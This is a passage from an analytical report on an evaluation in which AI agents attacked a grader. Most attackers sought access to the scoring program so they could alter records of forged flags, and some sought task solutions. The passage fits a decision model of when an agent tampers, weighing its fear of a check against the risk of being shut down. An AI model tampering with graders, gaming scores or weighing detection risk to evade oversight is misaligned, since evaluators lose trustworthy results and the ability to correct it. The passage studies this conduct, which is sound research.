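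Independent reviewers classified 97 of the 100 agents that joined the attack in its peak hour as seeking information about the scoring program or access to it. Fear of one check thus seems to have led agents to a worse offence, as Beccaria expected of people who already face a heavy penalty. This case also qualifies the finding that deterrence is absent from the record, since these agents did anticipate a sanction, disqualification, and responded by looking for a way round the check.

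In the simplest version of Graber's model, an agent with a forged flag compares doing nothing with attacking. Let

- π be its belief that the grader checks how it got the flag;
- ψ be the chance per hour that an attack lets it alter the record;
- η be the chance per hour, as the agent sees it, that someone shuts it down for attacking, which would give it a score of zero.

If it does nothing, it keeps its score with probability 1 − π. Altering the record would gain it the missing π, and a shutdown would lose it the 1 − π. It attacks if πψ is greater than (1 − π)η, which means

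π > η / (ψ + η).

Suppose an attacker has a 3% chance per hour of altering the record and expects a 1% chance per hour of being shut down. It attacks if it thinks the chance of a check is above 25%. Doubling the perceived risk of shutdown raises this threshold to 40%, as does halving the chance of altering the record. In Graber's full model, a method found by one attacker also helps everyone on the board, which lowers the threshold for agents that care about benefiting the others.

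A higher perceived chance of being caught therefore has opposite effects depending on the offence. Agents are less likely to attack when they have more fear of a shutdown, and more likely to attack when they have more fear of the grader. Telling agents that nobody will check their flags would remove the motive, but the test would then measure little. Graber prefers to keep the record where agents cannot alter it. With ψ at zero and some risk of shutdown, no agent in the model attacks unless it is certain of a check. Graber admits that this is almost true by definition, because the model gives agents no other reason to attack. In the peak hour, 89 of the 100 new attackers also looked for solutions to their tasks or private records of earlier attempts, and a tamper-proof record would not necessarily have stopped them.

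Neither risk was real. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check how agents had obtained their flags, and its monitoring raised no alert until 19 July, a week after activity on the board had died down. Nobody shut down an agent for attacking. Graber therefore sets the actual removal rate to zero and keeps only the rate the agents perceived, which they had no experience to correct.

That perceived risk is an inference. In the model, every agent on the board would eventually attack if it were zero, but 684 of 1,206 (57%) did. The rest could also have held back for reasons other than fear of shutdown. Some agents refused because they considered the attack unethical. Others may have run out of time, since agents that never attacked had a median of 6.8 hours left when they first read the board, compared with 26.2 hours for attackers.

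Graber's basic model reproduces the share of agents that attacked (54%) and the hour when the attack took off. But even with five parameters, it fits the growth of the attack less well than an S-shaped curve with three parameters and no theory behind it. Large changes in the two beliefs can also offset each other and leave the fit almost unchanged, so the data can't show how much risk the agents perceived. A later version gives agents different beliefs about the grader and takes the timing of the main technical discoveries from the record. Its error is less than half that of the S-shaped curve, which supports the idea that beliefs about the grader mattered. The model doesn't cover the agents that made those discoveries, only how the rest responded.
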